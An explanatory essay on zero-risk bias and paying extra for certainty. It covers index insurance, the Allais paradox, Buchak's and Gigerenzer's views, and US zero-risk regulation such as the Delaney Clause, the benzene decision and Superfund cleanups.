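Index insurance can fail to pay even when the insurer is honest and solvent. It pays a farmer according to a measure such as rainfall at a weather station, not the damage to her crop. This makes the policy cheap to run, because the insurer doesn't have to inspect fields, and the farmer can't increase her payment by neglecting the harvest. But she may get nothing if pests destroy her crop in a wet year, or if the station records rain that never reached her field. Economists call this mismatch between losses and payments basis risk.

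In 2016, the economist Daniel Clarke argued that low demand for index insurance can be rational. Buying it makes the worst outcome worse, because a farmer can lose her crop, receive nothing and still have paid the premium.

Suppose a farmer earns $1,000 in a good year and $400 when her harvest fails, which happens one year in five. An index policy pays $600, also one year in five, but pays nothing in 40% of the years when her harvest fails. It costs $150 a year and pays $120 a year on average.

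| | Chance | Income without insurance | Income with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest, no payment | 72% | $1,000 | $850 |
| Failed harvest, payment | 12% | $400 | $850 |
| Failed harvest, no payment | 8% | $400 | $250 |
| Good harvest, payment | 8% | $1,000 | $1,450 |

If her utility is the logarithm of her income, going without insurance is as good to her as a certain $832. A policy at the same price that paid whenever her harvest failed would leave her with $850 every year, so she would buy it. The index policy is only as good as a certain $804, so she should refuse it. If she could buy any fraction of it, she should buy about a fifth.

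Greater caution can make this policy less attractive, whereas ordinary insurance appeals more to people who dislike risk more. Even at a price of $120, a farmer would turn down the full policy if she were sufficiently afraid of a failed harvest with no payment, which would leave her with $280. Clarke showed that someone infinitely averse to risk should buy none of this insurance.

The calculation does not justify the Stanford students' choices, because their premium was small relative to the value of a house and the policy failed in only 1% of fires. The farmer's premium is 15% of her income in a good year, for a policy that does not pay in two out of five crop failures. Farmers' reluctance to buy index insurance is therefore poor evidence for a certainty effect, since people who obey expected utility may be just as reluctant.

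### Distrust of the insurer

Respondents may also have disbelieved the 1% figure, since someone told that an insurer rejects valid claims at random could reasonably suspect it of other bad practices. Under expected utility, a student who would pay $700 for a perfectly reliable policy should offer $500 if she thinks the insurer will reject about 29% of claims.

The random draw makes such a belief harder to justify, because the company cannot choose which claims to reject. In the German experiment, participants knew that a ball from a bingo cage would decide whether the insurer paid. Lambregts and colleagues guarded against suspicion by letting each student choose whether the early letters of the alphabet would bring good or bad outcomes, so an experimenter who wanted to cheat would not have known which letters to put in the bag. Distrust is therefore unlikely to explain most of the laboratory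 results.

Distrust of the insurer is a stronger candidate explanation outside the laboratory. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers refused claims from people who had home insurance but no flood cover, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many businesses went to court over claims for lost income. Customers who have seen this may expect an insurer to look for a reason not to pay. Biener and colleagues say that pessimistic beliefs could explain their results as well as a dislike of ambiguity could.

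People also misjudge an insurer's safety from common signals such as credit ratings. In a preliminary study, Zimmer and colleagues described an insurer with a BBB rating, which indicates good financial security and a default risk of about 0.3% a year. People estimated the risk at 8% on average, although the median estimate was 1%.

Distrust and a preference for certainty have different remedies. If customers overestimate the risk of default, publishing the true figure should raise demand, and a guarantee fund that pays when an insurer goes bankrupt should raise it further. If they assumed the policy was certain to pay, publishing the figure could put them off, as the 1% did at Stanford, and only the guarantee would help.

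## When paying extra for certainty is reasonable

An insurance guarantee fund costs money, as does almost any measure that eliminates a small risk. Whether the money is well spent depends on what else it could buy.

### What the last step can cost

Suppose a county has $12 million and three unrelated hazards, each of which would cause 10 deaths over the next decade. The county starts with the cheapest measures, so each additional death costs more to prevent.

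| Spending on one hazard | Deaths prevented by this step | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 million | 6 | $0.33 million |
| Next $2 million | 2 | $1 million |
| Last $8 million | 2 | $4 million |

If the county spends the whole budget eliminating one hazard, it prevents 10 deaths and 20 remain. If it spends $4 million on each hazard, it prevents 24 and 6 remain. The $8 million that prevents the last two deaths from one hazard could have prevented 16 deaths from the other two, so to justify eliminating the hazard, the county would have to value preventing each of those two deaths as much as preventing eight others.

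Real budgets can involve similar trade-offs. Baron and colleagues cite an estimate that cleaning up hazardous waste in the United States would cost $750 billion. They also cite the argument that a dollar spent on reducing radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, improves health more than a dollar spent on cleaning up waste.

The preference for zero also changes with wording. Students were keener on a vaccine described as fully protecting against one of two strains than on one described as halving the same overall risk. Most people also don't insist on zero when they can see that it prevents less harm. Only 11% of respondents ranked complete cleanup of one landfill first when it meant preventing one fewer case of cancer. If people drop a preference when they see the totals, a government has little reason to sacrifice lives to satisfy it.

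This argument applies mainly to zero-risk bias. A shopper who pays $5 extra for certainty gives up whatever else she would have bought with the money, but nobody becomes less safe. She still needs a reason to value the last reduction in risk more than the one before it, but that reason doesn't have to be strong enough to justify a death.

### Peace of mind

Paying extra for certainty can be reasonable when it ends worry. Suppose a hazard causes a person $5 worth of worry a year, whether the risk is 15 in 10,000 or 5 in 10,000, and she stops worrying only when the risk is zero. Paying an extra $5 a year to eliminate the remaining risk is consistent with expected utility, because worry is a harm like any other.

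It is less clear that relief from worry comes mostly from eliminating a risk entirely. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000), in *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, questioned 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. Worry largely explained people's desire for action, and it depended heavily on how likely they thought the harm was. If people worry less as harm becomes less likely, partial reductions also bring relief, which leaves less to gain from eliminating the remaining risk.

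Other evidence suggests that people's worry can depend very little on probability. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that when the chance of a loss was ambiguous, worry affected what people would pay for insurance much more than subjective probability did. Making the loss 1,000 times as likely had almost no effect on their offers. Someone who worries this way might get little relief unless the risk is eliminated entirely.

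Some patients describe this kind of worry. Ong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Patient perspectives on patient similarity-based risk communication for uncontrolled type 2 diabetes*, interviewed 18 people in Singapore after a doctor had shown them how often similar patients developed complications. Several said they wanted no risk at all. One patient feared being the one in a hundred, and another pointed out that 1% of ten thousand people is a hundred. A third patient accepted that 3% was low but still preferred zero.

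Twelve of the 18 patients already had chronic kidney disease, so they had good reason to worry about complications. But this was a small convenience sample, and nobody offered the patients a choice between eliminating one risk and a larger total reduction across several. The interviews show that a low percentage can fail to reassure people, but not what people would give up for reassurance.

Even if people stop worrying about a hazard once its risk reaches zero, they may start worrying about another. The Greensboro shoppers' answers gave little sign that they were paying for a general sense of safety.

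Reassurance can also come from measures that don't make people safer. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* gives the example of airport security, where screeners have routinely failed to find weapons in tests. Extensive precautions may lead people to drive instead of fly, which could cause many more deaths overall because driving is much more dangerous.

In the county, whether the relief of eliminating a hazard is worth paying for depends on where the money comes from. If 200,000 residents each paid an extra $40 in tax, the county could fund the last $8 million step for one hazard and still spend $4 million on each of the others. If the money came from the original $12 million instead, 14 more people would die.

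### Costs that end with the hazard

Eliminating a hazard can also end the expense of controlling it. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, countries had to keep vaccinating in case it returned, so reducing the number of cases saved only part of the cost. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, routine vaccination could stop everywhere. According to the organization's history of the campaign, eradication cost about $300 million and saved more than $1 billion a year.

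This kind of saving can make the last step in reducing a risk worth more than an equal earlier step, even to someone who places no special value on reaching zero. If eliminating one of the county's hazards freed $6 million otherwise spent on inspections, the county could spend $4 million on one of the remaining hazards and $2 million on the other. That would prevent 14 more deaths, enough to bring the total up to that of the plan that spreads the money evenly.

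But the savings come only if the hazard is gone and people can safely drop their precautions. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the smallpox virus, and some governments keep vaccine in case of an outbreak. A hazard that could return from a neighbouring country or an old pipe needs monitoring even when there are no current cases.

A household can save trouble in the same way, since a parent doesn't need to lock up a harmless toilet cleaner. That saving would mostly depend on removing every injury risk, because a bottle with safe fumes must still be locked up if it can burn a child's eyes. The shoppers' premium applied to each injury separately, so saved trouble probably explains little of it.

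### When the estimate may be wrong

People may have good reason to doubt a stated residual risk. Suppose engineers say that a filter will reduce the risk from a polluted well to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that they have made a mistake and the true risk is 1 in 100. The risk that residents should plan for is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595

or about 6 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong. A resident who accepts the engineers' figure will underestimate the benefit of closing the well.

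Closing the well also protects people if the original danger was greater than anyone thought. If the risk was 3 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a measure that halves it leaves 1.5 in 1,000, but one that truly removes the source leaves none. Even someone who only counts expected deaths, with no special dislike of ambiguity, should prefer the measure that is less likely to fail badly.

A claim of "zero" can be wrong too. If there is a 6% chance that the pollution has spread, and closing the well would then leave a risk of 1 in 100, the risk to plan for is again 6 in 10,000, and closing the well loses its apparent advantage. The comparison should therefore apply the same standard of doubt to both measures. Customers who distrust an insurer's stated chance of non-payment have just as much reason to ask who backs a guarantee.

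Doubt about the estimates would also have to be very large to justify eliminating one hazard in the county and ignoring the others. The three partial reductions should leave 6 deaths in total, or 2 per hazard. Even if elimination worked perfectly, it would be the better plan only if the partial reductions left more than 20 deaths, or about 7 per hazard.

### Fairness to the people left exposed

Partial reductions sometimes leave the remaining risk with a small group. Suppose a new water system lowers expected deaths from 4 to 1, but all the remaining danger falls on 100 people whose homes share an old pipe. Each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of dying. If the danger were spread over 10,000 people instead, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. One death is expected in both cases, but many people would think the town owed more to the 100 people who share the pipe.

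That is a good reason to spend extra on them, but it supports cutting their risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 nearly as strongly as eliminating it, so it isn't really a reason to value zero risk in particular. Fairness can also count against elimination, as in the 2017 health scenario, where people were reluctant to remove one patient's risk and leave another's unchanged.

Concern for particular victims can look like a mistake about numbers. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes that Americans' priorities often seem unrelated to how much harm different risks cause. He argues that these priorities mainly reflect judgments about the victims, though many scholars think people have misjudged the danger. If he is right, telling people how much harm each risk causes won't always change their priorities. Researchers can test for this by describing the same risks with the same victims and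 checking whether people still pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely.

### Savage, Allais and the independence axiom

The reasons so far are all consistent with expected utility theory, because each depends on either an extra benefit of eliminating the risk or a problem with the stated numbers. A different defence is that certainty itself deserves extra weight, which requires rejecting the theory's independence axiom.

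Leonard Savage, an American statistician who helped build the modern theory of expected utility, broke one of his own axioms when Allais presented the choices to him over lunch in Paris in 1952. Savage later reframed the gambles as lotteries with 100 tickets, like the numbered balls in the earlier table, and set aside tickets 12 to 100 because they paid the same under both options in each choice. On the other 11, he preferred a certain $500,000 to 10 chances in 11 of $2.5 million, so he kept his first answer and changed his second. He still felt drawn to his original preference but thought he had corrected an error.

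In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's response as genuine reasoning. Savage asked what he wanted if one of the first 11 tickets won, noticed that the choice made no difference otherwise, and drew a conclusion. He didn't start from the claim that a rational person must obey his axiom.

However, an economist can't use the method to correct someone else's choices. Another person could go through the same steps, find that she preferred the 10 chances in 11, and change her first answer instead. An observer who sees only the original inconsistency can't tell which answer she would change.

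Allais did not think that violating expected utility was a mistake. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) shows that he meant the problem as an argument about how a rational person should choose, and that most of his opponents already accepted that real people often violated expected utility. His standard of rationality was weaker than the independence axiom. It required only that a person rank the options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never choose a gamble with worse chances at every level of payoff.

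Allais gave two reasons for violating the independence axiom. A very prudent person may put great value on a guaranteed fortune but take more risk when no option offers a guarantee. He also argued that the possible outcomes of a gamble should be judged together, so an 11% chance of 100 million means something different when the other 89% also pays 100 million than when it pays nothing. The second reason is more general, because it could justify violations even when nothing is certain.

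Savage's table doesn't refute this. His reasoning depends on setting tickets 12 to 100 aside, and someone who thinks the outcomes belong together will object to that step. The dispute is largely about whether to take it.

Neither side's position in the dispute justifies zero-risk bias when all deaths count equally. In the town with the dangerous junction and the polluted well, closing the well leaves 10 expected deaths and rebuilding the junction leaves 8. If the deaths occur independently, the chance of 10 or more deaths is about 54% after closing the well and 28% after rebuilding the junction. The chance of reaching any other death toll is also higher after closing the well. A council that cares only about the number of deaths would therefore violate even Allais's minimal rules if it chose to close the well.

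### Sure losses and past risks

Defenders of independence argue that anyone who violates it can end up paying for nothing. In the version of the Allais problem on the website Read the Sequences, most people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000.

Suppose a woman with these preferences holds a ticket that pays $24,000 if a hundred-sided die lands on 1 to 34.

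1. Before the roll, she pays $1 to exchange it for a ticket that pays $27,000 on 1 to 33.
2. If the die lands above 34, she wins nothing and has lost her dollar.
3. If it lands on 34 or below, the seller tells her so without revealing the exact number. Her ticket now has a 33 in 34 chance of winning, so she pays another $1 to exchange it for the original ticket, which is certain to pay $24,000.

Whatever happens, she ends up $1 or $2 poorer than if she had kept her first ticket.

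She can avoid the loss by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, or by sticking to her original plan. As in the Russian roulette case, sticking to a plan means letting a risk that has already passed affect her choice. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this can be sensible. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child asks for another toss, pointing out that she preferred a toss to giving the treat away. The mother can reasonably answer that he has had his chance.

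The reply works because the first toss gave the child an equal chance, which he could fairly claim. It is less clear what the woman with the lottery ticket gained from the possibility that the die would land above 34. But the exchange doesn't show that paying extra for certainty is irrational in ordinary life, where there may be nobody to offer the second trade. Mongin notes that at the 1952 Paris conference Paul Samuelson presented an early argument for independence based on choices made in stages, and that Allais dismissed it as irrelevant.

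### Buchak's defence of caution

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a modern version of Allais's position in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worst outcomes, even if they agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome is. For three outcomes ranked from worst to best, her theory gives a gamble the value

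u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

where P₂ is the chance of getting at least x₂ and P₃ is the chance of getting x₃. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(P) equals P, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(P) equals P², a chance of improving on the worst outcome counts for less than its probability.

This is enough to produce the Allais choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 100 million has a utility of 1, and winning 500 million has a utility of 2.

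| Option | Calculation with r(P) = P² | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 100 million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 0.11² | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of 500 million | 0.10² + 0.10² | 0.02 |

Buchak's mathematics resembles that of the 1992 version of prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed to describe how people choose. But she interprets the weights as a person's considered view about how much a good chance of doing well can make up for a chance of doing badly.

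Rachael Briggs objected in 2015 that Buchak's theory can lead people to follow a plan that turns out worse than another available plan in every possible case, much as the woman with the ticket did. Richard Pettigrew argued the same year that expected utility can already represent such preferences if the description of each outcome includes the risk a person took to get it, which makes the disagreement partly about how to describe outcomes.

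Buchak's theory should apply to a person's whole future, in which even a certain prize leaves plenty of uncertainty about how life will go. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that, applied this way, the theory may no longer produce the cautious Allais choices that motivated it. This problem matters more for safety, because removing one hazard likewise leaves a person facing all the others.

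Buchak's theory also gives little support to a large certainty premium for small risks, though it can justify spending more on safety in general. With r(P) = P², a person values cuts in a small risk of death about twice as highly as expected utility implies, but she values the step from 5 in 10,000 to zero only 0.05% more than the step from 10 in 10,000 to 5. The function r would have to rise very steeply just before certainty to produce anything like the shoppers' answers.

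### Gigerenzer's criticism

Some psychologists object to treating departures from theories of this kind as mistakes. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) defines the "bias bias" as a tendency to find systematic bias where there is only random error, or no demonstrable error. Gigerenzer argues that researchers often choose a logical or statistical rule as the standard without asking whether following it would make people better off.

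Gigerenzer cites a 2016 review in which Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that supposed biases harm people. More than 100 studies reported circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but none showed that anyone could be repeatedly exploited as a result. In more than 1,000 studies of preference reversals, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared when people received financial feedback or others traded against them. Hundreds of studies of wording effects also produced little evidence of harm. Gigerenzer adds that this lack of evidence does not show that the biases are harmless.

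His criticism applies to some of the research on certainty. Random error can look like a certainty effect. The 42% of landfill respondents whom Baron and colleagues counted as biased included many who ranked a better plan first. A shopper who pays a few dollars extra for a harmless product has not obviously damaged her health, wealth or happiness.

It applies less well to public budgets. In the landfill question, choosing complete cleanup leads to an extra case of cancer, so the inconsistency does harm even if no trader exploits it. The people harmed are also usually strangers to those who choose. A council may never learn which deaths another budget would have prevented, whereas a gambler who loses money to a trader soon finds out.

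Gigerenzer also argues that people can learn to avoid such errors. In a two-hour course, college students learned to use natural frequencies, which express probabilities as counts such as 9 people out of 100. Their correct answers to problems about updating probabilities rose from 10% to 90% and were still at 90% three months later. Nobody tested the course's effect on the certainty premium, but the result suggests a fair way to find out how much of the premium comes from confusion. Researchers could teach people to count cases first and then ask what they would pay.

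### Telling a reasonable premium from a mistaken one

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that behaviour is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing the analysis. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he doesn't describe the reasoning that would lead her to change it. The test also depends on who presents the analysis, since Savage and Allais drew opposite lessons from the same choices. Still, a resident who would rather close the well after seeing the expected deaths under each plan has at least made an informed choice.

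A more demanding check is whether the premium behaves as the reason for it predicts.

| Reason for the premium | What should happen if the reason is real |
|---|---|
| Peace of mind | The premium shrinks if the person remains just as worried about other hazards |
| Saved costs | It disappears if inspections or vaccinations have to continue |
| Doubt about the residual risk | It shrinks when there is better evidence for the estimate, and when "zero" is doubtful too |
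| Fairness | It depends on who bears the remaining risk, and much of it applies to large cuts short of zero |
| Caution about the worst outcome | It depends on the person's total risk, however she divides that risk into hazards |

Under Prelec's weighting function, the extra value of reaching zero depends on how the buyer groups hazards. With the same setting as before, cutting an insecticide's risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero is worth about four times as much as cutting it from 10 in 10,000 to 5. Suppose the buyer adds this risk to a 1% chance of similar injuries from everything else in her house. The same two steps then lower her total risk from 1.10% to 1.05% and then to 1%. The second step is now worth less than 3% more than the first, although the insecticide and the injuries haven't changed.

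A premium that shrinks this much comes mostly from how she defined the hazard. The Greensboro shoppers' premium for each named injury might also shrink under such a test. The savings from eradicating smallpox would not, because counting the virus as two diseases wouldn't change what countries had been spending on vaccination.

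## Zero-risk laws and risks too small to regulate

In 1958, the United States Congress set a zero-risk standard for cancer from food additives. The Delaney Clause bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960 and later another for drugs given to farm animals. For hazards other than cancer, officials can consider how much of an additive people are likely to consume when deciding whether it is safe.

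Delaney was reacting partly to a decision about Aramite, a pesticide that causes cancer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small amounts of it in food, and Delaney wanted the door to such chemicals "slammed shut and locked", as the Ninth Circuit recounted in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a later case about the clause. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, gave Congress a scientific argument in 1960. He said nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials had no basis for choosing one. He added that people already faced some unavoidable carcinogens, which made it more important not to add others deliberately.

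### What better detection did

Scientists soon found many more carcinogens. The cosmetics industry later counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. Laboratories give animals very high doses to make the tests more sensitive. If a low dose causes tumours in 1 rat in 1,000, a test on 50 rats has only a 5% chance of producing even one tumour. But results at high doses don't show how dangerous a substance is in the amounts people eat.

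Chemists also learned to measure much smaller traces. Inspectors can enforce a ban on all traces of a substance only down to the smallest amount a laboratory can detect. If that amount falls from one part per million to one part per billion, the ban becomes a thousand times stricter without a change in the law. The clause for animal drugs exempts drugs that leave no residue in meat, but once the FDA's approved method detects a residue, the agency cannot treat it as absent, even if the risk is insignificant.

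Congress could block a ban, as it did after the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress required a warning label instead. Meanwhile, the FDA was becoming more confident in quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely a given exposure is to cause harm, according to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* by Cooper, a former chief counsel of the agency. Officials could use these estimates to argue that some carcinogens were too weak to matter.

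### Two dyes and four pesticides

In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It argued that the danger was a de minimis risk, one too small for the law or a regulator to act on. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA said any lifetime risk below one in a million would qualify as de minimis.

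The consumer group Public Citizen challenged the decision in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The D.C. Circuit judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that a person who ate one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxins (natural poisons from mould) every 250 days would face a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. But they ruled "with some reluctance" that the clause allowed no exception. They also saw that the rule could make people less safe, because a company that could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might legally replace it with a dye that was toxic in some other way and had a risk of 1 in 10 million.

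The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the same approach with pesticides. In 1988 it listed benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as carcinogens but continued to allow them in processed foods such as raisins and cottonseed oil, because it considered the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1992 that this also violated the Delaney Clause.

The law treated raw and processed food differently. A farmer could use a carcinogenic pesticide on raw tomatoes within a set limit, and the residue could remain in tomato paste if it was no more concentrated than that limit. If processing concentrated it further, the clause applied. The EPA cited a 1987 National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that this concentration might have little to do with cancer risk. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, the EPA also had a policy of cancelling the raw-food limit for any pesticide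 it could not allow in processed food, so the ban could spread to fresh produce.

The Supreme Court left the ruling in place. The Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* reported that the ruling might lead to bans on at least 32 pesticides, and that the head of the EPA had warned that more harmful ones could replace them.

In 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause through the Food Quality Protection Act. The EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm, in both raw and processed food. The clause still covers other food additives, colours and animal drugs, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it.

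### The withdrawal of Red No. 3

In January 2025, the FDA used the clause to withdraw approval for Red No. 3, a dye in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Two studies published in 1987 had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. In the Federal Register (2025), the FDA concluded that the dye raised a hormone to which rats are much more sensitive than people. Studies had found no cancer in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The dose that had no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones was more than 100 times the FDA's highest estimate of what people consume.

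The agency decided that the dye met its ordinary safety standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the clause required a ban anyway. In a public notice, FDA (2025) added that the evidence did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug manufacturers have until January 2028.

The FDA had already ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the same tumours. Its permanent approval for food remained in force, so for 35 years companies could use the dye in cake icing but not in lipstick. A strict rule protects people inconsistently if officials apply it to only some uses of a substance.

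### Where one in a million came from

The FDA's threshold was a convention, not a measurement of the risk people accept. In 1961, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute suggested treating a risk of 1 in 100 million as virtually safe. The FDA proposed that figure for animal drug residues in 1973, then settled on 1 in a million in 1977. Other agencies later used that level, sometimes as the strict end of a range. At Superfund sites, for example, the EPA generally aims for a remaining lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for the most exposed people.

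A common objection to such thresholds is that many negligible risks can add up to a large one. If a person faces n separate risks, each with probability p, her chance of suffering at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when the total is small. The next table applies this to chemicals that each carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It assumes that all 340 million Americans are exposed to every chemical and live for 75 years.

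| Number of chemicals | Combined risk to one person | Cases over a lifetime | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 340 | 5 |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 6,800 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 680,000 | 9,100 |

To show how small such risks are, the D.C. Circuit similarly calculated in the dye case that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 one-in-a-million chemicals to reach a hundredth of the risk of smoking. Across the whole country, that exposure would still cause about 9,100 cancers a year, even though the risk to any one person sounds small. By the same calculation, if every American used Orange No. 17 at the rate the scientists assumed, the expected toll would be only about 0.02 cancer cases over a lifetime.

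The objection is therefore sound for large numbers of chemicals near the threshold and weak for a few chemicals far below it. The totals may also be too high, since scientists often choose assumptions that overstate each risk. But a separate threshold for each chemical also makes the result depend on how regulators divide up the hazard. A mixture with a risk of 1.6 in a million would fail the test, but its two ingredients would pass if they were assessed separately at 0.8 in a million each. One remedy is to limit the total risk. The 1996 pesticide law is a step towards this, because it requires the EPA to consider the combined effects of pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

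### The benzene decision

Workplace law developed differently from food law. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA assumed that a carcinogen had no safe dose unless industry could prove otherwise, and it set limits for carcinogens as low as companies could feasibly meet.

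The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, argued that a workplace can be safe without being free of risk, since few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one left a "significant risk". The four justices noted that Congress had considered protecting workers from "any" impairment of health but changed the word to "material" after a senator asked what employers were supposed to do about mosquitoes in Florida. They also feared that OSHA's approach would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit, because workplaces contained thousands of suspected carcinogens.

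Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. A 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might. The examples leave a millionfold gap between them, and only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

The risk in the case fell inside that gap. An industry witness estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, this comes to

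2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) × 45 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000 for each worker. That is half of Stevens's example of a significant risk, but 500 times the FDA's threshold for dyes. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. The decision changed what the agency had to prove and delayed the rule by years, but the limit that workers eventually got was the same.

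### The cost of the last step at Superfund sites

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in a 1993 book that regulators often spend huge sums on "the last 10 percent" of a risk. His best-known example, quoted by Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, was a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. He said the site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Burning the soil would have cost $9.3 million and raised this to 245 days. But the site was a swamp where no children played, and at least half of the chemicals that evaporate easily would probably have gone by 2000 anyway.

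The example shows that an extra step can cost a lot and protect almost nobody. It doesn't show how common such cases are, because Breyer chose it to make a point. The $9.3 million bill also went to a company, which might not have spent the money on any other safety measure. Breyer supported his wider argument with a table of the cost per life saved by various regulations. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticised that table in 1998, because many of the rules had never taken effect and the table's compiler had replaced agencies' estimates of the lives saved with lower ones.

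Viscusi and Hamilton gathered more systematic evidence from 150 sites where the EPA chose a cleanup in 1991 or 1992. They estimated that pollution at these sites would cause 731 cases of cancer over 30 years and that the cleanups would cost $2.2 billion. That is about $3 million a case, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reported, which seems reasonable beside the $5 million that Viscusi and Hamilton took as the value of preventing a death. But they attributed 652 of the cases to a single site in Sunnyvale, California.

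| How the cost is calculated | Cost per cancer case avoided |
|---|---|
| Average over all sites | $3 million |
| Average without the Sunnyvale site | at most $28 million |
| Median site | $384 million |
| Median site, with different assumptions | $6.4 billion |

For the last row, Viscusi and Hamilton used average levels of pollution instead of high ones, assumed that cancers take ten years to appear, and discounted future costs and benefits by 3% a year. A ten-year delay at that rate raises the cost per case by only about a third, so most of the increase probably comes from using average pollution levels. The choice of which soil and water samples represent a site can therefore change the estimated cost per case severalfold.

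The median is also high because few people live near the pollution. The EPA assessed the risk to one exposed person and did not count how many people were exposed. It often assumed that somebody would build houses on a site, although The Wilson Quarterly notes that people lived on only 14 of the 150 sites. The median cleanup prevented 0.017 of a case.

*The Superfund Debate*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objected that Hamilton and Viscusi weighed the whole cost of each cleanup against the reduction in cancer risk alone. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often damage to the nervous system from lead. Some economists have tried to use house prices to measure the benefits of reducing such harms, but their results are disputed. Duke University's *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* points out that one influential analysis used the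 median price in each census tract, an area that may be several kilometres across, and could therefore miss effects on the nearest homes.

The figures also cover entire cleanups. They are strong evidence that many cleanups prevented little cancer for the money, but they do not show how much of the money went to reducing risks that were already low. To estimate that, researchers would need the cost and the remaining risk for several levels of cleanup at the same site.

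### Goals of zero for drinking water

Under American drinking-water law, the EPA sets a health goal and an enforceable limit for each contaminant. It sets the goal at a level where it expects no harm, without considering cost, and then sets the limit as close to the goal as is feasible. For carcinogens without a known safe dose, the goal is usually zero. The goal for arsenic is zero, for example, but water companies may supply water with up to 10 parts per billion.

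In 2024, the EPA set a goal of zero and a limit of 4 parts per trillion in drinking water for each of two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. It chose 4 because it thought that was the lowest level laboratories could measure reliably, so better instruments could again lead to a stricter rule. Water utilities and chemical manufacturers challenged the regulation in court. In May 2025, the EPA said it would keep these two limits but planned to extend the deadline for water systems to comply from 2029 to 2031.

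A goal of zero is less binding than the Delaney Clause and can change with the science. In 1998, the EPA set a goal of zero for chloroform, although its own experts thought the chemical caused cancer only above a certain dose. A federal appeals court struck down the goal in 2000 because the law requires the EPA to use the best available science, and the agency later set a goal above zero. The FDA had similar evidence about Red No. 3, but the Delaney Clause did not give it the same flexibility.

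### Whether any dose of radiation carries risk

Radiation rules in most countries are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. Because of this model, nuclear operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Operators can consider cost when deciding what is reasonable, so this is not a zero-risk rule.

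In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the model and the principle and to consider fixed limits instead. The order called the models flawed and said they led regulators to require protection against radiation below natural levels. It set a November 2026 deadline for final rules. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model.

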